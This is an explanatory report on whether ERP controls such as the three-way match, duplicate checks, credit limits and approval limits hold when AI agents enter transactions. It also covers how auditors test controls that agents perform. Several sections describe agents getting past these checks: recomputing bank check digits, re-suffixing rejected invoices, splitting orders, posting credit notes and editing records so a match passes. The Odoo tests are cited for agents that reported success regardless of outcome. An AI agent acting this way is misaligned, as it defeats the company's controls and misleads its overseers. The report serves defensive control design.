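Washington State lets some agencies approve transactions in their own software and skip the approval step in Workday, the state's ERP system. *Workday Auto Complete Approval*, from the state's Office of Financial Management, sets out the procedure. When an agency asks to skip the step, state accountants review the internal controls of its system and whether it has a valid need, and then approve or refuse the request. If they approve, technical staff add a flag to that one connection to Workday, and its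 transactions post without a second approval. Workday still applies all its posting rules and validations to them.

### Scripted robots, an earlier case

Companies had already met many of these problems with robotic process automation, in which a script operates the ordinary screens. SAP's server cannot distinguish a script's entries from a person's. SAP (2020) explains in a security guide to its scripting tool that a script has the same rights as the user who starts it and is subject to the same validation rules. Scripting is off by default, and an administrator can enable it for selected users or in a read-only form.

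Robots therefore go through the checks that an API may miss, but they can dismiss a soft warning, as a clerk can, and they work much faster. SAP warns that a faulty script is likely to enter more bad data than a person would before anyone notices. If the script runs under an employee's account, the log records the entries under that employee's name and may not show that a robot made them.

COSO, a committee of five US accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that many companies use to assess their internal controls. It commissioned *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), which draws on interviews with auditors and technology staff. The interviewees reported security weaknesses, software robots that multiplied without oversight, and staff losing knowledge of how a process worked. Employees outside the technology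 department can build a robot cheaply, without the testing that a normal program change would get.

The guide's 14 requirements include that a company should find out which robots matter to its internal controls and make sure that they do not weaken or bypass an important check. It should keep a list of the robots that run unattended and regularly compare it with those actually running. The people who write a change to a robot should not also put it into the live system. Auditors should be able to retrace everything an unattended robot did. Most of these requirements are ordinary general controls over programs, extended to scripts that many companies had not counted as programs. The interviews show what kinds of failure occurred, but not how often.

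### Whether every control has to run on every path

In *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, published by the accounting firm PwC in July 2026, Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026) argue that companies depend on the screen for many more of their controls than they realise. Many validation rules, approval steps and session controls exist only there. When a company connects another program directly to its ERP system, they write, bad transactions get in, approvals are skipped, and reconciliations fail months later. They expect APIs and AI agents to become the main route into these systems, so most transactions would bypass the checks on the screen.

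Stone and colleagues conclude that a control should apply wherever someone can start the operation, whether on a screen, through an API, in a scheduled job or directly in the database. They also conclude that auditors should test the control on each path by sending a transaction and watching what happens, because a setting shows only what ought to happen. They write that in the last two years audit firms have instead tightened their methods around testing through the screen. That was sensible when most transactions came that way.

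PwC's account of failed connections gives no number of companies or transactions, and PwC sells advice on controls. But SAP's support articles independently confirm the main point for the duplicate check, the custom sales check and the soft warnings. They also correct one detail. The accounting interface lacks SAP's duplicate check because SAP limited that check to online entries, so a company could move every check from the screen into the application program and still have this gap.

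Many of the most important rules still apply when a transaction does not come through the screen. A program can post the same invoice twice through SAP's accounting interface, but the interface still rejects an entry whose debits and credits differ. Dynamics 365 checks its table rules on every path unless a programmer has switched them off, and Washington's automatic approvals still go through Workday's posting rules. These rules mostly keep the accounts consistent. In the documented cases, the missing checks concern whether the company should pay at all, such as whether it has already paid, whether a manager agreed and whose bank account the money goes to.

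Testing the three-way match on two more entry paths would raise the number of tests from 72 to 120. An auditor can reduce this work by finding out which code each path uses. If two paths run the same program under the same settings, it may be enough to run the full set of tests on one and a single invoice that should fail the match on the other. An approval or duplicate check needs its own test on each path, including the case where the message is only a warning.

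## Which blocks still hold when the user is a software agent

When an ERP system rejects an invoice, a script stops and a clerk usually asks for help. A software agent can read the error message, change the entry and resubmit it as often as its instructions and budget allow. It can also use any entry path, including those that skip some checks. A block that is good enough for clerks may therefore not hold for agents.

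### What ERP agents do in late 2026

ERP vendors' agents mostly prepare routine transactions. In CIO&Leader's *How SAP Is Building AI Agents*, an SAP executive gave the example of agents that create standard purchase requisitions from planning runs, which calculate the parts a factory will need.

Microsoft's Business Central has a Payables Agent that reads incoming email, opens the invoices, matches them with the company's records and prepares entries for a person to approve. Its Sales Order Agent writes quotes, handles emails that clarify a request and turns approved quotes into orders. Both became generally available with an update that began reaching customers on 8 May 2026, according to *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) by Braintree, a consultancy that implements the software. Oracle lets companies build their own agents, which can start work when a user types a request,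 when an email arrives or on a schedule.

### Whose permissions an agent uses

According to a compliance brief by SAP (2026), each of its AI agents, called Joule Agents, has its own identity instead of a shared system account. When an agent acts for an employee, it can use only a subset of that employee's permissions. The same role checks and approval workflows apply to agents as to people, and the log records an agent's blocked actions as well as its completed ones.

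In Oracle's Fusion cloud applications, an agent's requests carry the identity of the user who runs it. Oracle's *Identity propagation, agent-team building blocks, security personas, and layered controls* gives the example of a manager who asks an agent for a subordinate's details. Fusion checks the manager's rights, so the manager can't use the agent to look up someone outside the team. A company can also require a person's approval before an agent creates, changes or deletes a record.

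These limits work well when an agent acts for an employee. But Oracle also lets scheduled agents run under a service account, and SAP's subset rule covers only agents that act on someone's behalf. An agent that works through the invoice inbox at night may not be subject to any employee's $10,000 approval limit. In that case, it can do whatever the company has allowed its account to do.

SAP's documents also differ on how complete the limit is. The compliance brief states that the system enforces it. SAP slides on agent identity list three checks on each request: whether the user may run the agent, a narrowing of the permissions the agent receives, and the application's usual permission check. A note on the slide says the narrowing includes roadmap items, which suggests that SAP had not finished it. A company can test the limit by asking an agent to do something that the employee may do but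 the agent may not.

### Four conditions

Whether a block holds against an agent depends on four conditions:

- **Path.** The check runs on the route that the agent uses.
- **Reach.** The agent cannot change the check's settings or the data it compares.
- **Independence.** The records that the check compares come from different sources.
- **Refusal.** The check rejects or holds the transaction instead of showing a warning.

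The same conditions apply to clerks, but they are harder to meet with agents. For example, companies have a strong financial reason to connect agents through an API, where several of SAP's checks don't run by default. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) tested agents on Odoo, an open-source ERP system. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.37 per task when it wrote programs that called Odoo's API and $76.88 when it worked in a browser. It also solved more tasks through the API.

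What an agent can do depends on every tool it can call. SAP offers a Security Assistant Agent that creates users and adds or removes their permissions in response to plain-language requests. It is meant for administrators, who already have the right to make these changes. A purchasing agent that could send it requests might be able to expand its own permissions.

The table applies the four conditions to the blocks described so far.

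| Block | Runs on the agent's path? | Beyond the agent's reach? | Independent records? | Refuses? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debits equal credits | Yes | Yes, fixed in code | No, it checks one entry | Yes | Holds, but a false entry can balance |
| Formats and look-ups | Usually | No, the agent picks the value | No | Usually | Holds for form, not for truth |
| Duplicate check | Not on SAP's accounting interface | No, the agent types the reference | Only if the agent copies references faithfully | If set to "error" | Stops exact copies |
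| Three-way match | Only in invoice verification | Only if the agent can't edit orders, receipts or tolerances | Only if others order and count | Holds the payment | Strong if duties are separate, otherwise empty |
| Credit limit | At the steps the company chose | Only if the agent can't edit limits, dates or credits | Mostly | If set to block | Holds, even against split orders |
| Approval limit | Not if the agent can post directly | No, the agent picks the order size | Yes, a person decides | Yes | Holds for each order, not for the total |
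| Soft warning | Often not | Does not matter | Does not matter | No | Does not hold |

### Field validation and retries

Error messages about format are precise enough for an agent to use them to correct its entry. In trials by Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), reported in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Odoo rejected wrong field names and badly formed data but didn't flag entries that broke company policy. An agent that keeps correcting its entry until Odoo accepts it may still end up with a well-formed transaction that the company prohibits.

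An agent can get past the check digits in a bank account number by recalculating them. Suppose it sets up a supplier from a scanned letter and misreads the final 32 of GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 as 23. The check digits, 82, no longer match, so the system rejects the number. A clerk would look at the letter again, because few people can calculate check digits in their heads. An agent can work out that changing 82 to 34 makes the number valid. The system then accepts GB34 WEST 1234 5698 7654 23, which is a different account.

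This example is hypothetical, and a well-instructed agent would reread the letter. But check digits protect against slips only if the user copies them from the supplier. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no right to enter bank details.

### Duplicate invoices

An agent can create a duplicate by resending an invoice when its connection to the ERP system drops before the reply arrives. If the duplicate check runs on the interface the agent uses and returns an error, it blocks the second copy. On SAP's accounting interface, both copies post.

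Rejecting a duplicate invoice may only delay its posting. An agent told to post the invoice can add "-2" to the reference, as SAP recommends for corrected invoices, and report the task as complete.

One remedy is to have an ordinary program copy the reference from the document, remove punctuation and suffixes, and compare the result before the agent's entry goes in. Another is to search the log of blocked actions that SAP describes for refused invoices that were soon followed by an accepted one with the same supplier and amount. A clerk might produce such a pair a few times a year, so a sudden cluster under an agent's identity would be easy to notice.

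Agents can also produce duplicate invoices when the master data contains more than one record for the same supplier. Braintree warns that an agent matching invoices against these records will prepare wrong invoices as quickly and confidently as correct ones. The duplicate check won't catch a copy that the agent has filed under the supplier's other record.

### The three-way match when one agent makes every record

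Agreement among the three records proves less as an agent gains permission to write more of them. In the earlier example, the company ordered 100 bearings at $50 each and received 90, but the supplier billed for 100 at $53. The company owes $4,500, and the table shows what the match does as the agent gains permissions.

| What the agent may do | Order price | Recorded receipt | Difference found | Result for the $5,300 invoice |
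|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | $50 | 90 | $300 on price, $500 on quantity | Payment held |
| Also edit orders | $53 | 90 | $530 on quantity | Payment held |
| Also record receipts | $53 | 100 | None | Payment goes out, $800 too high |

The agent could make either edit in good faith. It may conclude that the order price was out of date and, because the supplier's delivery note lists 100 bearings, that the warehouse missed ten. Someone who asks an agent to "resolve the blocked invoice" is asking it to make the records agree, and each correction does that. The tolerances and the program are the same in all three rows.

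Having a different agent enter each record helps only if the agents use different evidence. If a receiving agent and an invoice agent both read the supplier's documents, both records depend on the supplier, even though the log lists two identities. A warehouse worker who counts the delivered goods, or a scale that reports to the ERP system, is a better source than a second agent.

### Credit limits

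A credit limit is harder for an agent to get around than the other money checks, because splitting an order doesn't change the customer's total. If the company has set the check to block orders over the limit, and the check runs when Microsoft's Sales Order Agent or another program creates the order, it should stop the agent as it would a clerk.

An agent can get past a credit limit block if it can change the figures the block adds up. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) describes agents that handle customers' accounts, match incoming payments and propose credit notes. Suppose such an agent can also post credit notes, and a customer with a $100,000 limit and $90,000 of exposure orders $12,000 of goods. The order would be blocked because it would bring exposure to $102,000. If the agent first posts a $2,000 credit note, exposure falls to $88,000, and the order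 passes because it brings the total to exactly $100,000.

An agent that can change due dates could also move an order beyond the credit horizon. A second credit check at delivery would catch that, but it would not catch a credit note. Uniqus Consultech recommends that an agent not be able to authorise a credit it has proposed.

### Splitting orders at speed

An agent acting for a buyer with a $10,000 limit can't place a $200,000 order, but it can place twenty $10,000 orders within minutes. A person who did this would probably know they were getting around the rule, while an agent might do it because the first attempt failed and smaller orders went through.

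*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the per-purchase limit, but the total is $270, which only a check on cumulative spending would catch.

If a company gives each of five agents its own identity, as SAP's design does, a limit on total orders per user counts each agent's orders separately. Kurady and colleagues point out that a total for the wrong group of transactions is wrong even if the records are complete. Adding up orders by supplier, or by the employee the agents work for, avoids this problem.

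The order of steps also matters. In one example, an insurer refers customers with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, but it doesn't run again when a new document raises the total by $75,000 to $285,000. A purchase order has the same problem if an agent can add a freight charge after the approval step. Checking the final amount before the order goes out would fix this. Both examples are constructed rather than observed, but the same problem can arise with any approval limit.

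### Warnings

A soft warning doesn't stop an agent, and on some paths the agent never receives it. An agent could read all 711 of the messages that the London trader overrode and still proceed. A company that relies on warnings should turn the important ones into errors on the paths that agents use.

### Tests of agents in a live ERP system

The Odoo tests show how agents handle rules that the ERP system does not enforce. Ivanov and colleagues set up a fictional company in Odoo and gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task, constraints and a policy rulebook. In one example, the agent had to supply two customers with chairs by set dates while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. A program then compared the final database with the correct result.

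On ten easy scenarios, Claude reliably scored above 80%. As the number of constraints grew, both models began to ignore some of them. An agent told to buy only from American suppliers chose ones with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names instead of checking their addresses. In other runs, agents looked up the margin and delivery rules correctly but then did not apply them. The agents almost always reported success, regardless of the outcome.

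Rana and Ivanov followed this up with ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo based on interviews with ten ERP practitioners. Some rules are in the instructions and others are in the records, for example in notes on a supplier. Across 15,000 trials, agents met every explicit requirement in 25.9% and found the cheapest or otherwise best solution in 17.4%.

The other 74.1% includes agents that ran out of time or left a customer without goods, not only agents that broke rules. The 25.9% average also includes weak models, two of which scored zero on every completed trial that used mouse clicks and screenshots. The strongest models at the time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did better, and newer models would probably do better still. Agents that used the API solved 70.5% of easy tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 22.3% of hard ones.

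When agents met all the requirements, their solutions averaged 93.4 out of 100, close to the best possible. They therefore failed mainly by breaking or missing rules rather than by making poor business choices, and a hard block can prevent at least some of those failures.

Software companies' own tests are less informative because they measure accounting skill rather than what a block does. In 2025 Penrose Labs, a New York research team, released AccountingBench, which asks models to close the books of a real business using a year of its financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* treats it as evidence that popular models were not suited to accurate accounting. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks and the best was 77.3% accurate. DualEntry's *Elon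 Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that no model passed 85% in a later round. DualEntry argues that companies need controls in the system around the model, but it sells accounting software with such controls.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The best evidence on hard blocks for agents comes from customer service. Researchers use a simulated airline in which a customer asks an agent to book, change or cancel flights, and the agent has a written policy and a set of functions that change the database. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, compared putting the policy in the agent's instructions with enforcing it in code. Their system has two stages:

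1. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the policy, links each rule to the functions it concerns, and writes a check for each function along with tests.
2. While the agent works, the check runs before each function call. If the call breaks a rule, the check refuses it and returns an explanation, and the agent can try something else.

Agents made ten attempts at each of the 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With the policy only in the instructions, they succeeded in 45% of attempts and got 22.7% of the tasks right all ten times. Repeating the policy before every action raised the share of tasks they got right all ten times to only 27.3%. With the rules in code, they succeeded in 68.5% of attempts and got 50% of the tasks right all ten times.

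When a model wrote the checks from its own reading of the policy, its code passed 75% of 61 tests that the researchers had written by hand. When people linked the rules to the functions first, the best model's code averaged 82%. Even an imperfect block helped much more than a reminder, but a company would not want a payment block that is wrong in a quarter of test cases.

Later work suggests that the code can be much better. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned an updated version of the airline policy into 16 refusal rules in one step, and the rules gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written cases. The refusals can also guide an agent. For example, the policy doesn't allow changes to the cheapest tickets, so the agent had to upgrade the ticket before changing the flight. When it asked for the change first, the rule refused. ERP systems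 do something similar when they reject an invoice entered before the goods receipt.

In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an AI drafted rules for airline, retail and telecom agents, and researchers corrected them by hand, ending with 45 rules covering 43 functions. Two of the rules were stricter than the written policy, so they could refuse permitted actions. Enforcing rules in code appears to have little effect on running time or cost. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), it changed the average running time by under 7% and the average cost by under 4%. By contrast, *NOMOS* (2026) reports that having a second language model read the conversation and judge each action took 74% longer on average.

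*PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that the published checks of Zwerdling and colleagues receive the function call but not the conversation, although their paper describes checks with access to both. Without the conversation, a check can't verify that a customer agreed to a cancellation. The three-way match also can't verify that a buyer phoned the supplier about a price. To verify either, the system would need a conversation record that the agent can't write itself.

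Restricting an agent's tools limits which actions it can take but does not make it follow rules, because it can still take a permitted action at the wrong time. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents given tools by role with agents given everything at once. On an easy customer-service policy, the role-based agents did no better.

A separate program that tracks the whole process may help agents follow policy. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), such a program turned the policy into a sequence of required steps and guided the agent through them. The share of tasks that agents got right in all four runs rose by 20 percentage points on average. ERP workflows have long done the same for people by requiring approval before posting, at least in systems where nobody can skip it.

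No study here tests rules enforced in code in an accounting system. The Odoo tests left the rules in text, and the tests of rules in code used airline and retail customers. Enforcing the rules in Odoo would probably have prevented many of the failures, but how many is unknown.

### Agents compared with tired staff

Employees also break rules, and in some ways agents are better able to follow them. An agent does not get tired or fall into the habit of clearing every alarm because most are false. It can compare two long lists digit by digit, a task the students who checked data by eye did very badly. In the comparison of role-based tools, agents looked up the current policy in 179 of 180 trials, whereas few clerks would check the manual for every transaction.

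The airline results also suggest that agents are consistent on the tasks they can handle. The agents with the policy in their instructions got five of the 22 tasks right on all ten attempts, and succeeded about 29% of the time on the rest. If an agent had a 45% chance of success on every attempt regardless of the task, it would get all ten attempts right on about one task in 3,000.

Agents therefore probably follow simple written rules more consistently than busy staff. However, their errors cluster by type of case, as errors from a wrong software setting do, so an agent that misunderstands credit notes may mishandle most of them until somebody notices. These studies compared agents with other agents, not with accounts payable staff, so the size of the difference is not yet known. The advantage is largest for repetitive work with clear rules, where an ordinary automated block is usually cheaper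 and more reliable than an agent or a person.

### Whether rules in the core are enough

Consultants disagree about how well existing ERP controls contain agents. Deloitte's *Lean, composable, and agile* argues that companies should keep the rules, data structure and workflows rigid in the core of the ERP system, especially for financial accounting and accounts payable, while agents work at the edge and follow the core's rules. On this view, an agent is another way of entering transactions, and the core blocks those that break its rules.

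KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that agents can combine roles that a company has kept separate. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, can run a purchase from start to finish. If the agents share a model, one flaw in it can affect them all, just as the three employees who handled the Revlon payment shared one misunderstanding. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) notes that an agent identity that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments holds all the rights that the company had divided among several people.

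*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), from the accounting firm PwC, extends the concern beyond a single ERP system. It describes a technology company with agents in four systems. One closes sales, another records the revenue, a third buys outside services to fulfil the contract, and a fourth updates the sales staff's commission. Every agent had suitable permissions and every access review passed. After nine months, internal auditors found 87 sales on which the commission exceeded the profit margin, because nobody had looked at the whole transaction. PwC doesn't name the company, and the example may be hypothetical.

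Deloitte is right about rules that the core can express as a condition on its own records. The credit limit is one such rule, and the airline experiments support moving as many rules as possible into code. Segregation of duties is different, because the system will accept every step from an account that has all the rights. The core also can't check a rule that depends on data in another system, such as the commission in PwC's case.

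Agents can weaken an approval even when none of them has the right to approve. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer sends any application with three or more problems to a senior reviewer. An application arrives with four, but one step merges two addresses, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Only one problem remains, so the reviewer never sees the application, even though each step stayed within its authority and the rule was applied correctly. The remedy is to count the problems in the original documents rather than in the agents' summary.

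Separation among agents has to be built into their permissions. Uniqus Consultech recommends that the identity processing invoices have no right to change supplier records, and that payment depend on independent approval and fixed rules that the agent can neither satisfy nor alter. In the bearing example, the invoice agent could read but not edit the order and the receipt. A different identity would propose price changes, and the buyer would approve them.

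The company also has to control who can start each agent, as it would with the accounts behind a purchasing portal. An employee who can run both the agent that creates suppliers and the agent that releases payment blocks should count as having both rights. Oracle assigns the right to run an agent by role, so a company can include that right in its review of conflicting staff permissions.

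## When an AI agent performs the control itself

A company can also use an agent to do the checking. In KPMG's example, an agent performs a three-way match on documents in several formats, following business rules that a user or another agent gives it as instructions. In a larger workflow, an orchestrator assigns the match to one agent, research into any differences to another, and messages to the supplier to a third. It then sends the resolved case for final approval.

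An agent is useful for this work because it can read documents such as emails and contracts. If a supplier bills bearings at $53 instead of $50, an ordinary match blocks the invoice. An agent could find the supplier's email about a price rise, compare it with the contract and conclude that $53 is right, which no tolerance setting can do. But the agent may reach a different conclusion about the same invoice on another day, which an ordinary match never does.

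### Automated or manual

Auditors test an automated control once because software treats the same transaction the same way every time, but they test a manual control many times because people vary. An agent's results can vary as a person's do, and a flaw in its model can affect thousands of items, as a wrong software setting can. It therefore makes sense to test a control that an agent performs with the larger samples used for manual controls, and to protect it with the change controls used for automated ones.

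Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026), in *AI for ICFR*, written for the accounting firm Crowe, come closest to a classification. (ICFR is internal control over financial reporting.) They distinguish two arrangements:

| | A person approves each output | A person monitors and steps in |
|---|---|---|
| What the control is | The person's review, with AI as an aid | The automated process itself, with oversight of its performance |
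| Where it fits | Estimates, disclosures and other areas of judgement | High-volume work with clear rules and tolerances |
| Evidence for the auditor | Sign-offs, repeated work or other corroboration | Exception logs, history of settings, proof that staff resolved alerts in time |

The first arrangement resembles the treasury employee's review of the payment list, an IT-dependent manual control, and has the same weakness. If the reviewer approves 400 matches in ten minutes, the agent is in practice the only control. Elggren and colleagues report that the second arrangement is not yet widely used near financial processes, because it is harder to establish who is responsible for the result.

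IT general controls matter in both cases, but BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that they matter much more when a company relies on the AI. The usual categories, such as access and program changes, still apply and now also have to cover the model, the programs that feed it data, the software that coordinates the steps, and the agents themselves.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision on 2% of invoices, at random. It passes a test of one invoice 98% of the time and a test of 25 invoices about 60% of the time (0.98^25). An auditor who wants 90% confidence that the error rate is below 2% must test 114 invoices and find no errors.

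The same failure rate also does more damage at higher volume. A treasury employee who skips 2% of daily reviews misses five a year, while an agent that wrongly decides 2% of 100,000 invoices a year makes 2,000 errors.

A larger sample is still weak evidence if it contains few invoices that the agent should reject. If 1,000 of the 100,000 invoices are improper, an agent that approves everything is right 99% of the time, and a random sample of 25 contains no improper invoice 78% of the time. The auditor therefore has to include many invoices with known faults. One such invoice per condition is enough to test an ordinary match, but an agent may catch an overcharge in one test and miss it in the next.

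Errors may also cluster in one type of document. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes a case in which a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs and much worse on scanned faxes. Suppose 4% of invoices arrive as faxes, and an agent gets half of those wrong and all others right. Its overall error rate is again 2%, so a random sample of 25 invoices still has a 60% chance of containing no errors. Sampling 25 faxes instead would reduce that chance to about one in 33 million, but the auditor would first have to suspect that faxes are a problem.

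### Why last year's test expires

An auditor can rely on last year's test of an automated control only with evidence that the control has not changed. An agent has more parts that can change, and the company does not control all of them:

| What can change | Who changes it | How the company would know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Often the vendor | A version number or notice, if the vendor provides one |
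| The prompt (the agent's written instructions) | Anyone with the right to edit it | A version history, if the company keeps one |
| The contracts and policies that the agent looks up | Staff who add or replace documents | A log of changes to the documents |
| The choice of model for each task | The orchestrator, if it has that freedom | A record of the model used for each item |
| The invoices themselves | Suppliers | Monitoring of results |

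COSO describes a legal team whose tool got worse after a vendor updated the software that turns scanned images into text. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team returned to the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a fault can last up to three months before anyone notices it.

In the other case, an AI process recorded expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. After a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost, although nobody had changed the program. Staff found the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, and it contributed to an adjustment the following month. COSO presents these cases without naming companies.

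A company that uses a vendor's agent usually cannot inspect the model, but it can ask for a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect customers' accounts. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents, and that vendors' AI certifications generally don't cover the risks relevant to financial reporting. At a minimum, a company should know when the vendor changes the model and repeat its tests before the new version starts approving invoices.

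### COSO's guidance of February 2026

COSO published guidance on 23 February 2026 to help companies apply its 2013 internal control framework to generative AI. The guidance does not update the framework or set requirements, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). Its main principle is that a company should treat an AI's outputs as claims to validate, because they can be "confidently wrong". People should check more where an error could do more harm.

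COSO recommends that companies manage prompts, thresholds and the sources an AI searches as they manage other system settings, with documented approvals, a version history and a way to restore earlier versions. The people who configure the AI should not also approve its outputs. For important uses, the records should let an investigator find the prompt, output, model version and settings behind a decision.

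COSO also defines when a company relies on AI. It does so when management depends on the AI's outputs as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or working. COSO gives an example on each side:

- **Reliance.** The AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output.
- **Non-reliance.** The AI suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items and documents the review.

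A company that relies on AI for a control over financial reporting must meet the usual evidence standards for such controls. It should document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its samples, resolve exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. COSO allows less evidence when the company does not rely on the AI.

The words "or a sample" make the second example questionable. If an accountant repeats 25 of 10,000 matches, the company still depends on the AI for the other 9,975. BDO's paraphrase of the definition has a better test, which is whether management has "sufficiently" repeated or independently validated the work. An auditor would be wise to treat a small sample as a way to measure reliance on AI rather than to avoid it.

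One of COSO's examples is an agent that reconciles accounts. It posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and the change must be logged. The company also samples the results afterwards and monitors the model for changes in behaviour.

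The important word is "validated", because a confidence score of 0.95 does not by itself mean that 95% of such matches are right. A company can validate a threshold in four steps:

1. Collect past items for which it knows the correct match.
2. Run the agent on them and record each confidence score.
3. Count the errors among the items above a proposed threshold.
4. Raise the threshold until the error rate is acceptable.

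If the agent makes three errors in 1,000 matches above the threshold, the measured error rate is 0.3%, and the true rate is probably below 0.7%. This result applies to the kinds of items tested. A new invoice layout could make the agent less accurate without lowering its confidence scores.

COSO also suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change. An ordinary match that approves one invoice above its tolerance has a fault in its program or settings, but an agent that does the same may still be within an error rate that the company has accepted. COSO expects companies to set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. The ranges are meaningful only if the company sets them before it sees the results. The company should first consider whether it needs generative AI, since COSO accepts that simpler automation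 can be more reliable.

### What audit firms and standard-setters have added

The audit firms mostly agree that testing at a single point in time is not enough. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* calls for continuous monitoring and warns that "set-and-forget" does not work. One measure it recommends is the share of AI outputs that people override. If that share falls from 3% to 0.2%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading its output. Elggren and colleagues expect external auditors to look for evidence that management found and corrected problems throughout the reporting period.

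In its note on the COSO guidance, KPMG says that testing methods are still evolving and that confidence scores and accuracy dashboards themselves need validation. It also advises companies that correct a fault in their AI to consider whether it was a control deficiency. Otherwise, a team could rewrite a prompt after a run of wrong approvals without ever reporting the weakness.

In May 2026 the PCAOB planned a research project on the growing use of technology-based tools by auditors and by the companies that prepare accounts, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026). Thomson Reuters reports that a later list of possible projects mentioned artificial intelligence by name. In June the PCAOB created a process for audit firms to consult its staff on how its standards apply, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).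 The PCAOB's 2024 amendments on electronic analysis do not cover AI specifically, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society.

The SEC's accounting staff might issue reminders and questions about AI in financial reporting instead of prescriptive rules. In *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, Ho quotes deputy chief accountant Michal Dusza, who said in June 2026 that the pace of change made prescriptive rules hard to write. One concern was whether management knows which of its service providers use AI and what assurance those providers give.

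Auditors in the US therefore have to apply AS 2201 in its current form. An agent that interprets supplier emails using a model the vendor updates several times a year scores high on three of the standard's risk factors: judgement, complexity and change.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed revisions to three standards on 5 August 2026. IAASB (2026) describes them as part of a decade-long modernisation that also takes account of technology. Comments are due by 15 December, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026).

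At present, an auditor must examine every material class of transactions or balance directly, however low the risk. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper by the Australian standard-setter, explains a proposal to let auditors rely on tests of controls alone in narrow circumstances. The risk could not be significant or near the top of the scale, and the controls would have to reduce it to an acceptably low level. The proposal covers controls in general, but if an agent performed such a control, mistakenly believing it to be accurate would be more serious because the auditor might not examine the transactions themselves.

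In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued a practice aid that covers the difference between AI and standard automation in assessing risk. Bacudo reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026) that the institute will add more detail on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose again that an agent decides on 100,000 invoices a year and gets 2% wrong. The table compares three designs under illustrative assumptions, including that the person who examines an invoice always decides correctly.

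| Design | Assumption | Wrong decisions left | Invoices a person examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | None | 2,000 | 0 |
| Agent proposes, fixed rule decides | Rule stops 90% of the errors | 200 | 1,800, plus false alarms |
| Agent decides, person samples | Person repeats 300 decisions | About 1,994 | 300 |
| Two models check each other | Errors are independent | 40 | 3,920 |
| Two models check each other | Half of each model's errors are shared | 1,000 | 2,000 |
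| Two models check each other | All errors are shared | 2,000 | 0 |

An AI agent can supply the data for a control while a fixed rule makes the decision. For example, the agent might read a scanned invoice and enter its price and quantity, which the three-way match then compares with the order and the receipt. If the agent misreads the price and it no longer agrees with the order, the match holds the payment. The rule catches only errors in the fields it compares, so a misread invoice number gets through.

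The best evidence for this design comes from airline customer-service tests, where rules written in code raised agents' success rate from 45% to 68.5%. The code failed up to a quarter of the researchers' tests, so a company needs to test the rules as well as the agent.

COSO's auto-posting example also uses a fixed rule, but that rule depends partly on the agent's own confidence. A rule that compares the agent's entry with a warehouse count is stronger because the count doesn't come from the agent.

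**The agent decides and a person samples.** Sampling measures an agent's error rate but corrects few of its errors. In the example, 300 checks would find about six errors, with only a 0.2% chance of finding none. The company would learn that its agent has a problem, but nearly all the wrong decisions would stand until somebody reviewed the remaining decisions.

A person who checks a sample of the agent's decisions should repeat each one without first seeing the agent's answer, since checking by eye did not significantly help the students in Barchard and Pace's experiment. The sample also should not depend on the agent's account of its work, because an agent may report success when it has failed, as agents did in the Odoo tests.

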